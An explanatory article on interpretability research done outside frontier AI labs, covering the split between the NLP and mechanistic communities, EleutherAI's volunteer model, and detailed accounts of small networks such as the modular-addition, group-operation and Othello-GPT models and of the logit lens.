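# Interpretability Research by Students, Academics and Volunteers Outside Frontier AI Labs

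## Who does interpretability research outside frontier labs, and how they came to do it

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside neural networks. A neural network acquires its abilities by training on data, without anyone writing down the rules it follows, so the people who build one usually cannot say how it arrives at a given output. Interpretability researchers try to work this out from the numbers inside the network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which people understand a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it more precisely.

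Part of this research takes place at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. University staff, students, hobbyists, fellows of training programmes and employees of small non-profits do a large part of it elsewhere. The term "outside researcher" covers everyone who does interpretability research without working for a frontier lab.

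### Basic concepts

A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which stay fixed when it is used. Its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses its weights and activations to predict the next one.

Given the text "ABABA", where A and B stand for any two tokens, a person would guess that B comes next, and a language model usually predicts B too. One mechanism behind this prediction is the induction head. Anthropic researchers found induction heads in very small models, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) then studied them at length. An induction head is a kind of attention head, a component of transformers (the networks behind most current language models) that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones.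 It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so each B in "ABABA" is marked as preceded by A. At the final A, the induction head attends to the positions marked this way, copies the B it finds there, and makes B more likely as the next token.

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise that token's score. Because the tokens are random, memorising which words tend to follow which would not help, so a head that passes the test is applying a general rule.

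The two heads form a circuit, a set of components inside a model that together carry out one identifiable task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define a circuit formally in *Unboxing the Black Box*. They represent the network as a directed graph G = (V, E), with neurons V and weighted connections E. A circuit is a subgraph C = (V_C, E_C), with V_C ⊆ V and E_C ⊆ E, that performs one coherent computation. Researchers often use a coarser graph whose nodes are whole attention heads, as in this example.

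A researcher who wanted to check whether each B carries the information "preceded by A" could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations. The researcher would run the model on many texts, save the activations at every position, and train the probe to predict the previous token from them. High accuracy would show that the information is present, but the model might not use it. A probe can also be accurate when the model has learned nothing. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes an experiment in which Zhang and Bowman trained classifiers to read grammatical categories from networks with random weights, and the classifiers reached quite high accuracy. The random activations still encoded which words were nearby, and the classifiers may have learned the grammar themselves.

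To test whether a model uses a component, researchers change the component's activation during a run and check whether the output changes. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an intervention of this kind on induction heads. The experimenters gave language models artificial token sequences with a pattern to pick up, and set the output of every induction head to zero. Accuracy fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. In a model with 3 billion, it fell sharply but stayed above chance. When the experimenters instead zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen other heads, accuracy dropped slightly or hardly at all. Without this control, the large drops might have been explained by the number of heads removed rather than by which heads they were.

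Olsson and colleagues also make a much broader claim, that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to improve its predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this as the prediction error at the 500th token minus the error at the 50th. Across 34 transformers and more than 50,000 trials in which they disabled a head, they found that induction heads form early in training, just when in-context learning suddenly improves. They describe their evidence as strong and causal for small models that consist only of attention heads, but mainly correlational for large models.

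### Kinds of outside researcher

Induction heads were first described at a frontier lab, but much of the later work on them was done elsewhere. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues at ETH Zürich studied how training produces these heads in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025). Using a minimal task and a modified transformer, they proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the possible weight settings. In their experiments, only 3 of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head, and the time it took to appear grew with the square of the input's length.

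University groups like this one are the longest-established outside researchers, and junior people do much of their work. The eight organisers of the 2026 BlackboxNLP workshop, the main academic meeting on the analysis of language models, are three faculty members, three postdocs and two PhD candidates. Undergraduates and self-taught programmers usually enter the field through online communities or mentorship programmes, which pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a fixed term. The best known programme is MATS, whose summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Other researchers work for small non-profits such as EleutherAI, which began as a hobby project and still works largely in public.

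The line between research inside and outside frontier labs is blurred. In a lab-mentored project, an outside researcher does the work under a mentor employed by a frontier lab, and it is often hard to tell from the finished paper whose idea it was. Such projects need to be counted separately wherever credit is in question. Researchers also change employers. The review by Sharkey and colleagues lists authors from institutions including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT, Northeastern, Tel Aviv University, EleutherAI and MATS. It gives one author's affiliation as Anthropic, with a footnote explaining that he did the work before he joined. A count by current employer would wrongly classify his contribution as lab research.

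### The academic language community

The oldest part of the field grew out of natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle human language. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date its focused analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks to 2016 or earlier. Their paper is the fullest history of how the field split in two, and both researchers come from the older, academic half. By the end of 2018 there was enough of this work for a survey, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (Belinkov and Glass, 2018), which traced some of its ideas to before the recent revival of neural networks.

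The first BlackboxNLP workshop met in October 2018 at EMNLP, a large NLP conference. Its organisers, Alishahi and colleagues, received 75 submissions, and more than 600 conference attendees signed up. The best-paper award went to Giulianelli and colleagues, whose paper already combined a probe with an intervention. English verbs agree with their subjects in number ("the keys are", "the key is"), and the team wanted to know how a language model keeps track of this across a sentence. They trained classifiers to read singular or plural from the model's activations, and used them to find when and where the information was present. When a classifier was wrong, they nudged the activations in the direction that would have made it right, which also improved the model's own predictions.

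Early on, members of this community also disputed whether attention patterns explain a model's output, and they criticised probing studies that lacked proper baselines, meaning simpler methods to compare against. By 2020, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main scholarly society, had added an interpretability track to its main conference.

### The Circuits posts and the second community

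Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits thread, a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021 about networks that classify images. At the time, most interpretability work on images produced saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer, and researchers were growing sceptical of them. Olah has said he wanted a term to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency work.

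Saphra and Wiegreffe think the Circuits group and the NLP researchers had so little contact partly because machine learning researchers generally treated vision as core to their field and language as an application. Saphra found that more than three times as many papers at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference.

Several of the Circuits researchers then moved to Anthropic and in 2021 turned to language models. They described their aim as reverse engineering the models, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. Although this direction had been new in computer vision, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

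Many of the people drawn to the new work came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Many worried that advanced AI could threaten human survival and hoped that understanding models better would lower the risk. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two discussion sites popular with people who have that worry, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against formal publication because it might speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. As a result, many NLP researchers did not know that the second community existed, and its members could interpret the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. This informal sharing still distorts attempts to measure the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 23 publications for 2024 when they searched Web of Science for "mechanistic interpretability"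 together with "machine learning", but they point out that such databases do not list blog and forum posts.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic" and the charge of reinvention

Once both groups were studying the same language models, it became unclear what the word "mechanistic" was for. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- The narrow technical meaning covers research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network, by way of its intermediate activations. The account of how induction heads complete "ABABA" qualifies.
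- The broad technical meaning covers any description of a model's internals, whether or not it establishes a cause.
- In its narrow cultural meaning the word refers to anything that comes from the community around the Circuits work.
- In its broad cultural meaning it takes in all interpretability research, especially on language models.

Some researchers want an even stricter standard, which requires explaining the complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet it, because one would also have to explain how the model recognises "ABABA" as a repeating pattern of two tokens, and how it gets from attending to the earlier B to predicting B.

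The prize-winning 2018 paper looked inside a model, changed what it found there and measured the effect. That arguably makes it mechanistic in both technical senses, but not in the narrow cultural sense, because its authors belonged to the other community. Saphra and Wiegreffe sort papers this way, by how the lead authors entered the field. They also quote the NLP researcher Jacob Andreas, who suspected that the distinction was mainly one of "the authors' social network".

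From 2023, the newcomers published at academic conferences, and NLP researchers complained in public. Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper ignored about five years of work on its topic, including direct precedents and better baselines. Michael Saxon described a group of people who study large language models without seriously engaging with the NLP literature. Andreas joked that it was the time of year when "we reinvent probing again", and Yoav Artzi and Shauli Ravfogel said that particular results were not new.

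These are social media posts about particular papers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe chose them to document a mood. Nobody has counted how often reinvention happened, but there is firmer evidence that newcomers often did not know the older work. Reading lists in popular tutorials for people entering mechanistic interpretability began with work from 2021 or 2022. Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an activation from one run with the matching one from another. In a widely read guide, Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, credited it to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. He also classed activation patching as mechanistic in that guide, but classed the 2022 paper that used it as not mechanistic.

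The charge is weaker for circuits. NLP researchers had already described single attention heads with predictable behaviour, but Saphra and Wiegreffe grant that the work on induction heads went further, because it explained behaviour by how two heads work together. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report the newcomers' defence that detailed mechanistic explanations gave deeper insight into model behaviour, and they believe the dispute benefited both sides. Their account of the history draws on Saphra and Wiegreffe, so it is not independent confirmation.

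Saphra and Wiegreffe still credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability as a whole popular and bringing it much of its energy and money, including millions in grants from charities concerned about AI risk. Students ask specifically to work on mechanistic interpretability, and many older NLP researchers have adopted the label to take part in the discussion. NLP researchers are still more likely to use linguistics and formal language theory, while the mechanistic community prefers circuits and tends to follow Anthropic's lead, as it did with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few interpretable directions. Saphra and Wiegreffe also warn that people concerned about AI risk might one day decide that interpretability is not worth their effort, and that some of the money would leave with them.

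### EleutherAI and open volunteer research

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a Discord server for people who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. *Year One*, EleutherAI's first-anniversary blog post, calls it a "little hobby project". According to Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), most early members were software engineers, machine learning hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group released several language models that anyone could download, and took up interpretability among other topics as it grew.

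The group did its research in public from the start. A member with a question would usually run the first experiments alone, then recruit volunteers on the server once others showed interest. When the plan was definite enough, the team could ask for time on shared computers and might get its own channel. Nearly all discussion was written and public, so people in distant time zones could follow it, and anyone could read a project's whole history and offer to fix a bug. Phang and colleagues found that the informal tone made people more willing to share half-tested guesses and negative results, which conventional papers often leave out. They recall that some people with little computer science background and no research experience became core contributors or led projects within weeks.

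They are members describing their own organisation, and they call that last observation anecdotal. They also acknowledge that volunteers lost interest, delivered late or did not deliver at all, and that projects slowed down. Anyone could take an idea from an open channel and publish it first without giving credit, and better-funded groups could carry it out faster. EleutherAI sometimes cited its own tweets to show that it had been first, but eventually accepted such losses as a consequence of working openly. It also could not screen every conversation for potentially harmful information.

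The organisation has since become more formal. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023, and The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* reported that 20 researchers could then work for it full-time. In late 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators, and it still makes little distinction between them on its server. EleutherAI's *Building the Global Research Community* reports more than 200 active members a month, in over 30 countries. The server is now meant for researchers, though, and the institute asks beginners who want to learn about AI research to mainly watch.

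Beginners can apply to EleutherAI's summer programme, which members started in 2025 without a budget because so many inexperienced people were offering to help. It received more than 500 applications and accepted 142 people. About 70% of them (99 people) were still active at the end, a rare figure for how many volunteers stay. At least four workshop papers followed, and most of the participants involved had not published before. Interpretability was one of several topics, and only one of the four papers has an obvious connection to it.

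### Meeting places in 2026

The two communities now share many meetings. BlackboxNLP received 99 submissions in 2025 and accepted 28 full papers and 26 extended abstracts. ACL's *The 8th BlackboxNLP Workshop* (2025) lists mechanistic interpretability first among its topics. A ninth edition was due in Budapest in October 2026. The newer community also has its own workshop at the large machine learning conferences. At the first, held at ICML in 2024, Saphra was on a panel with Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind. The second, at NeurIPS in 2025, drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. They planned the third around a newer disagreement between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches to the field. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop due to meet in Seoul in July 2026 was open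 to work at any stage, including unpublished work, according to its call for papers, which makes it easier for students with early results to take part.

Smaller meetings have grown too. The New England Mechanistic Interpretability (NEMI) workshop had over 100 submissions and nearly 300 attendees in August 2026, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). Five students at the university organised it and invited anyone interested in the subject, whatever their experience. Its senior committee included Saphra and Aaron Mueller, who also co-organises BlackboxNLP.

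The Mechanistic Interpretability Discord, started in 2023, has over 3,000 members, but its organisers say in *Mechanistic interpretability discord events and research*, a funding appeal on Manifund, that it has never been very active for its size. They run its reading group in their free time and say they might have to stop if other jobs take up that time. Weekend events require a smaller commitment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Hackathon 4*, in June 2026, invited participants to find teammates on an interpretability server on the Friday and submit a research project by the Sunday night.

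## Small networks that outside researchers explained in detail

The networks that outside researchers have explained most completely are very small, and each does one task with known rules. One adds numbers, and another predicts legal moves in a board game. Because the researchers could calculate the right answer for any input, they could test their explanations much more easily than explanations of a language model. Other outside researchers later revised the first explanation of each network.

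### A network that adds modulo 113

In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 50 and 80 is 17, because 130 is 113 more than 17. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task and reverse engineered them. Neel Nanda, who did most of that work, was an independent researcher, as were Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith. Lawrence Chan and Jacob Steinhardt were at the University of California, Berkeley. Nanda had left Anthropic a few months before he published the first results, according to his blog post *Interlude*, and he wrote that the investigation would never have happened without the mentorship he received there.

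The main network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads two numbers, a and b, and scores each of the 113 possible answers. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing. Training takes little computing power. A repeat of the run, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *Grokking on modular addition*, lists training times of about 21 minutes on a single L4 graphics card and roughly three hours on an ordinary processor.

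Early in training, the network got all the training pairs right and did badly on the test pairs, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden late generalisation grokking. A team at OpenAI first reported it in 2022, also in small networks trained on mathematical tasks.

The algorithm that Nanda and his co-authors found in the finished network uses trigonometry. The network represents each number as a point on a circle, by the sine and cosine of an angle. The angle for a is 2πka/113, where the frequency k sets how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two inputs by identities that many people learn at school, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, which gives the sine and cosine of the angle for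 a + b. The last step compares this angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. The score for c is a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over five frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

For a = 50 and b = 80, the right answer is c = 17. Here a + b − c is 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns and the cosine is 1 at every frequency. For the wrong answer c = 18, a + b − c is 112, and the cosine is below 1 at every frequency. The table gives these values and those for another wrong answer, 25.

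| Frequency k | c = 17 (right) | c = 18 | c = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.712 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.367 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.651 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.692 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.969 | −0.418 |
| Sum with equal weights | 5 | −1.967 | 1.395 |

The column for 25 shows why the network needs several frequencies. 25 scores almost as well as 17 at k = 14, so with that frequency alone, a little noise could reverse their order. But 25 scores close to the minimum at k = 35, so adding the scores across frequencies clearly separates the two.

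The formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. The team also tested it by altering the scores and the neurons' output and measuring the test loss, which is lower the more probability the network gives to the right answers. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five, so the rest had been noise. The loss halved when they restricted the neurons' output to the ten directions that the formula needs, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they removed only those ten directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm, but each used only three or four frequencies, and these varied between networks.

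Because the team knew the algorithm, they could see what happened before the sudden jump. Throughout training, they measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For about the first 1,400 passes, the network only memorised. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, its test loss stayed flat, but its performance on the training pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies. The test loss dropped only after that, as the network lost its memorised answers. The team attributes both changes to weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, because the trigonometric solution needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

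*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, calls grokking the setting where researchers have demonstrated such progress measures most completely. It notes, however, that they usually derive the measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and his co-authors could not predict when the jump would come. The review also describes a later theory by Varma and colleagues, which treats grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. The theory led to two new predictions, that a network could also lose its ability to generalise ("ungrokking") or acquire it only in part ("semi-grokking"), and experiments confirmed both.

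### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can learn more than one way to do modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, using the SuperCloud computing cluster at their university, MIT. They compared a standard transformer with one whose attention they held constant, so that its attention layer could add information from the two inputs but not multiply it. The standard transformer used the method that Nanda's team had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm, while the one with constant attention used a new method.

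In the method called the pizza algorithm, the network again places a and b on a circle, but then averages the two points, which gives a midpoint inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the slice of the pizza in which the midpoint lies. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) explains that the pizza algorithm adds vectors, so it doesn't need the multiplication that the clock algorithm uses to add angles.

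A pizza fails when a and b lie opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. This weakness appears in the formula for the scores, which for modulus 59 is

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

The first factor depends on the distance between the inputs and shrinks towards zero as they approach opposite sides of the circle. The second is the clock's formula. Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and found that the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores, against 75% for the clock formula. The network uses several circles, which compensates for inputs where the first factor is close to zero on one of them. It got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

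The team then trained many networks with attention at various strengths between constant and normal. The learned algorithm switched abruptly from pizza to clock as attention grew stronger, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Of the networks that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers had representations that counted as circular. These percentages depend on a strict threshold for circularity and on the unusual range of attention strengths, so they do not indicate how common clocks are in ordinary transformers. They do show that perfect accuracy is weak evidence of which algorithm a network has learned.

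Researchers still disagree about how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines one of the pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues released, along with a clock network, and finds the same pattern in both. In a network that adds modulo 59, for example, a neuron with frequency 15 that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers about 4 above and 4 below it, because 59/15 ≈ 4. Each group of neurons therefore narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and several groups together leave only one. In the table above, for instance, 17 and 25 are 8 apart, and 113/14 is about 8. The paper compares the procedure to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. At this level of description, clock and pizza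 are the same algorithm, though they carry out the individual steps differently.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks through training to explain why different networks end up with different frequencies. It finds that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the winner depends on how strong each frequency happens to be at the start and how well its phases are aligned.

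### The dispute over group operations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a mathematical group, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every member has another that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, called S5, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Two teams of outside researchers trained the same kind of network to combine shuffles and gave different explanations of how it works.

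*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) came first. Bilal Chughtai led the project and ran all the experiments as a fellow of MATS, then called SERI MATS, and Nanda supervised him. Nanda was still independent but about to join DeepMind when the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him for an episode released that February.

They proposed that the network turns each shuffle g into a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). To score a candidate answer c, the network multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. This sum, called the trace, is highest when c is the right answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), twice the formula that Nanda's team had found. For the main S5 network, the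 predicted scores from just two sets of matrices explained 85% of the variation in the actual scores, and removing them ruined the network's performance.

Chughtai and his co-authors mainly wanted to know whether different networks learn the same things. They looked at seven groups and trained 50 networks on S5 alone. All the networks they analysed seemed to use the matrix algorithm, but the sets of matrices and the number of sets varied between networks, even when only the random starting weights differed. The researchers concluded that understanding one network is not enough to understand others trained on the same task.

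Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment for shuffles of five and six cards in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the trivial case of single numbers that record whether a shuffle is odd or even. Dashiell Stander, Qinan Yu, Honglu Fan and Stella Biderman were at EleutherAI, and Yu also had a post at Brown University and Fan at the University of Geneva. The company Coreweave donated the computing power.

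In their alternative, a neuron checks, for example, whether two shuffles in a row bring card 5 to slot 1. The first shuffle moves card 5 to some slot, and the second moves the contents of some slot to slot 1. Card 5 ends up in slot 1 exactly when these two slots are the same. In the team's example, the first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron, depending on where it sends card 5. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which slot it moves to slot 1. If the slots match, the two contributions cancel. Such checks for the 25 combinations of card and final slot are together enough to identify the combined shuffle. The networks also group shuffles in other ways, and mathematicians call these groupings cosets.

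These neurons output zero whenever their input is negative, so a total of −2 gives the same output as a match. The networks get around this with extra neurons that use the opposite signs. Stander and colleagues reasoned that if this account were right, the networks should work better with neurons that output the absolute value of their input, because one neuron could then do the whole check. They made that change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². The matrix account does not predict this improvement. When they reversed the signs of both contributions, accuracy stayed at 100%, but reversing only one reduced it to zero, as their account predicts.

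Most of the evidence for the matrix account also fits the coset account. Stander and colleagues prove that a network that counts shared cosets will produce scores that correlate with the matrix formula, even if it contains no matrices. They thank Chughtai for discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]".

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, set out to combine the two explanations. They also tested their own explanation with compact proofs, which use an explanation of a network to derive a mathematical guarantee about its performance. They worked partly within MATS, on grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and the non-profit Timaeus provided some of the computing power. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026)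 mathematically analyzes how networks learn, during training, to combine the members of a group. To keep the analysis manageable, the researchers train the networks on every possible pair, which leaves no test pairs on which grokking could appear.

### A network trained only on Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games. They wanted to know whether a network trained only to continue sequences learns more than surface statistics, a question people were also asking about language models. The team worked at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University,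 with support from fellowships, the National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund.

Othello-GPT has eight layers. Its training data contained neither the rules nor any picture of a board, yet its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

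The team then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only use weighted sums of the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong, not much better than the 27% for linear probes on the untrained network. Probes with an extra layer of neurons got 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with 26% on the untrained network.

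The probes had an extra layer, though, so they might have worked out the board themselves, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. The comparison with the untrained network is some evidence against this, and the team's interventions are better evidence. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then checked whether the network's predictions matched the legal moves on the edited board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 mistakes compared with 2.59. The network evidently uses the information that the probes read.

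Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the Othello board was essentially nonlinear, but this conclusion depended on how they had labelled the squares. Nanda suspected that the network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. According to his write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he got the core results in about 20 hours over two and a half days, as a personal project and not as work for his employer. He could start immediately because Kenneth Li had published the model's weights and data. The full paper, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), lists Nanda as independent. Andrew Lee, at the University of Michigan, ran all its experiments, and Martin Wattenberg of Harvard had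 also worked on the original study.

A linear probe classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never more than 75% with "black", "white" and "empty". Because the players alternate, a black disc is "mine" when black is about to move and "yours" one move later. A probe for colour therefore has to combine the disc's owner with whose turn it is, which a probe with an extra layer can do but a weighted sum can't.

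The new labels also made the network easier to control. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction to the activations. This left an average of 0.10 mistakes, about as few as the more complicated original method. They could also erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction. In hindsight, labels based on the player to move suit a game with the same rules for both sides. Nanda and colleagues took the original choice of black and white as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a model.

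*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) makes the same point with better baselines. It measures how well one could guess the board from where the discs were placed, ignoring all colour changes. A linear probe for black and white does worse than this guess, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the changes. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" closes 92% of the gap between the guess and perfect accuracy.

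The explanation of Othello-GPT is still incomplete. From around the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the correct board, which suggests that the network does not always work out the board first. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, and that the network contains several circuits for the same task. Editing the network's internal representation of the board still changes its predictions late in the game, so the network still uses that representation to some extent.

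Othello-GPT has remained a popular subject for outside researchers because it is small and its weights are public. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for neurons that follow explicit rules of the game. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) examines what the separate probes for the 64 squares have in common. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test with seven families of language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. The blog post *othello gpt 1* (2025) describes a much smaller project, 16 hours of work over two days on a network with 6 million weights that plays on a 6-by-6 board. It reports several new linear features and uses them to interpret part of an attention head.

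### Why these successes may not be typical

The modular addition result showed that a researcher could take a trained network and recover an algorithm they had not expected to find. Until then, it was reasonable to doubt that this was possible. In a later self-review of his original post, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda considers this demonstration the work's main impact. He also writes that people often overrate the work, and that he had half-accidentally picked a problem where interpretability was unusually easy, with a small model and a clean mathematical task.

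Stander and colleagues similarly studied only networks that had fully grokked, because these often contain cleaner circuits. They list other advantages that nobody has with a real language model, such as access to every possible input and a large body of existing mathematics about the task. Even so, they found the project difficult and the result surprising. Researchers are also less likely to write up a network they failed to understand, so the published cases don't show what fraction of attempts succeed, even for small networks. Testing whether the findings hold in large models requires separate experiments.

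An explanation that fits 128 networks with different starting weights is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It may still fail for a slightly different architecture, as the clock algorithm did when Zhong and colleagues held attention constant.

A detailed explanation can also be wrong. Chughtai and colleagues had four kinds of evidence for the matrix account, including interventions, and the networks were tiny. A second team found the problem by rebuilding the same set-up, which took few resources, and devising an experiment that could distinguish between the two explanations. Few explanations of larger models have been checked this way, and producing such explanations by hand takes much more work. Nanda and his co-authors said that their own analysis had required a great deal of manual effort, and that larger models would probably need automated methods.

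## Methods that passed between outside researchers and labs

The logit lens, sparse autoencoders and transcoders are among the best-known interpretability methods that work on many language models, including large ones. Outside researchers published early versions of all three, and frontier labs later extended them to models whose internals only the labs could access. A hobbyist devised the logit lens alone. Outside researchers and Anthropic developed sparse autoencoders for language models in parallel, and the outside work appeared first. The paper that established transcoders came from a lab-mentored project, so outside researchers and the lab share the credit.

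### The logit lens

A transformer keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token it reads, and each layer adds to that vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix to get a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. It then turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

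A hobbyist who writes as nostalgebraist applied the same last step to vectors from earlier layers. The forum post *interpreting GPT* (2020) reports that the results usually make sense. When GPT-2 reads "GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers predict "oreceptor" and later layers predict the correct continuation, "oregressive". After "model with 175", the middle layers predict "million". The model finally predicts a comma, but the text continues with "billion", so the lens can also show how a wrong answer develops.

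If h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ, and F_ℓ is what the next layer adds, then

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ).

The model's final scores therefore depend on h_ℓ plus everything that the remaining layers add. The logit lens treats those additions as zero:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = Norm(h_ℓ) W,

where Norm is the model's usual rescaling step and W is the matrix that produces the scores.

As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate its vectors in every layer and still perform exactly the same computation, and the logit lens would then produce nonsense. The post gives two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Each layer adds to the existing vector, which makes it easy to leave most of the vector alone, and weight decay favours many small changes over a few large ones.

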